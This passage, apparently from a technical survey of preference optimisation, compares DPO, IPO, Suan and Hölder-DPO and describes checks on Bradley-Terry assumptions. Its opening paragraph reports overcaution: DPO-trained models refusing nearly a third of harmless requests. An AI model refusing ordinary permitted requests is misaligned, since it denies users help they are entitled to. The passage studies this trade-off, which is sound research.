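DPO made the models safest on HarmBench but also made them refuse nearly a third of harmless requests. IPO added few such refusals but improved safety much less. The safe response always wins in these data, and when labels are this unanimous, only IPO limits the gap between preferred and rejected responses. That is consistent with the result, though IPO's penalty setting could also explain its small effect. Whether DPO increases or reduces refusals also depends on the data. In Razin and colleagues' work on likelihood displacement, DPO made models refuse less, but most of their pairs compared one refusal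 with another.

Suan abandons DPO's derivation and starts from the updates that training should make. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+m\right)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\!\left(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

With the offset $m$ at 1, a pair of equally probable responses gets a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, so training on the pair slows sooner. The second term grows when either response's probability rises above or falls below its value under the reference policy, which resists displacement. The first term resembles a Bradley-Terry loss, but it can't be a model of choice because it would give each of two equally probable responses a 73% chance of beating the other.

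The comparison is somewhat tilted towards Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings on Llama-3.1 but ran the other methods with their published defaults. The tuning used three of the benchmarks in their study, though not HarmBench, OR-Bench or MMLU. At every value of $\beta$ they tried on the same model, Suan was more helpful and refused less than DPO and SafeDPO. They did not compare Suan with RL. They also did not test elaborate jailbreaks, so the results concern plainly worded requests.

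### Checks that would reveal a bad assumption

The easiest check is calibration on held-out pairs. Developers group the pairs by predicted win rate and count how often the predicted winner actually won. If responses predicted to win 80% of the time win only 65%, a group of 400 pairs is enough to show the problem, since the standard error is 2 percentage points. The cause could equally be the link function or overtraining. A model can also pass this check and still favour the response with the lower average utility, as in the example of the divided population, where a prediction of 54% for A is perfectly calibrated. The check also covers only the kinds of response in the dataset, which may differ from what the trained policy writes.

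Testing for cycles requires new data in which people judge each pair among three responses several times. With 50 votes per pair, a true 70% majority is nearly three standard errors above an even split, so a cycle of 70–30 majorities would usually be detectable. A confirmed cycle rules out any model that gives each response a single score. Finding no cycle doesn't confirm the Bradley-Terry model, because in that model two of the majorities also determine the size of the third. If they imply that A should beat C 88% of the time, a result of 75% would count against the model even without a cycle.

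Developers can refit with more weight on some pairs to test whether the scores depend on the weighting. If the model is correct and there is enough data, the scores stay the same. In the 70–30 cycle, they changed with the sampling. The scores can also change because the policy can't express the true reward, as Gopalan and colleagues showed. Fitting a flexible reward model to the same reweighted data helps to separate these explanations, because its scores should hold steady if the policy's limits are the only problem.

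Swapping the logistic link for another is less informative. After rescaling, the normal link predicts almost the same choices except on pairs where one option is strongly favored, so the comparison needs many such pairs. Both fits also assume that each option has a single score, so comparing them cannot test that assumption.

Separating results by annotator group shows differences that pooling hides. In the divided population, neither group chooses at a rate close to the 54% predicted for everybody. This check requires a record of who gave each answer, which Anthropic's dialogue data lack, and it finds only the divisions that somebody recorded. It can't settle whether the minority's stronger preference should count for more.

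Developers can also search for individual labels that look wrong. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, cite estimates that over 25% of the feedback in Anthropic's data is inconsistent. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies DPO's update by a power of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded choice. If that power is 1, the weight on a pair that the policy misorders by 3 falls from 0.95 to 0.05, the same as in KTO. Extreme pairs then have almost no influence, a property that Fujisawa and colleagues prove DPO, IPO and three more robust variants lack. Developers can then use the trained policy to flag these pairs as probable errors. Removing the flagged pairs from Anthropic's data improved alignment across several methods.

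The proof assumes that the model can reproduce the correct data exactly and that it gives mislabelled choices almost no probability. If 95% of people prefer A, a vote for B has a predicted probability of 5% and looks like a mistake, even if it accurately records what the other 5% want. Removing such votes makes the remaining data fit the choice model better, so developers should run the other checks before cleaning the data.
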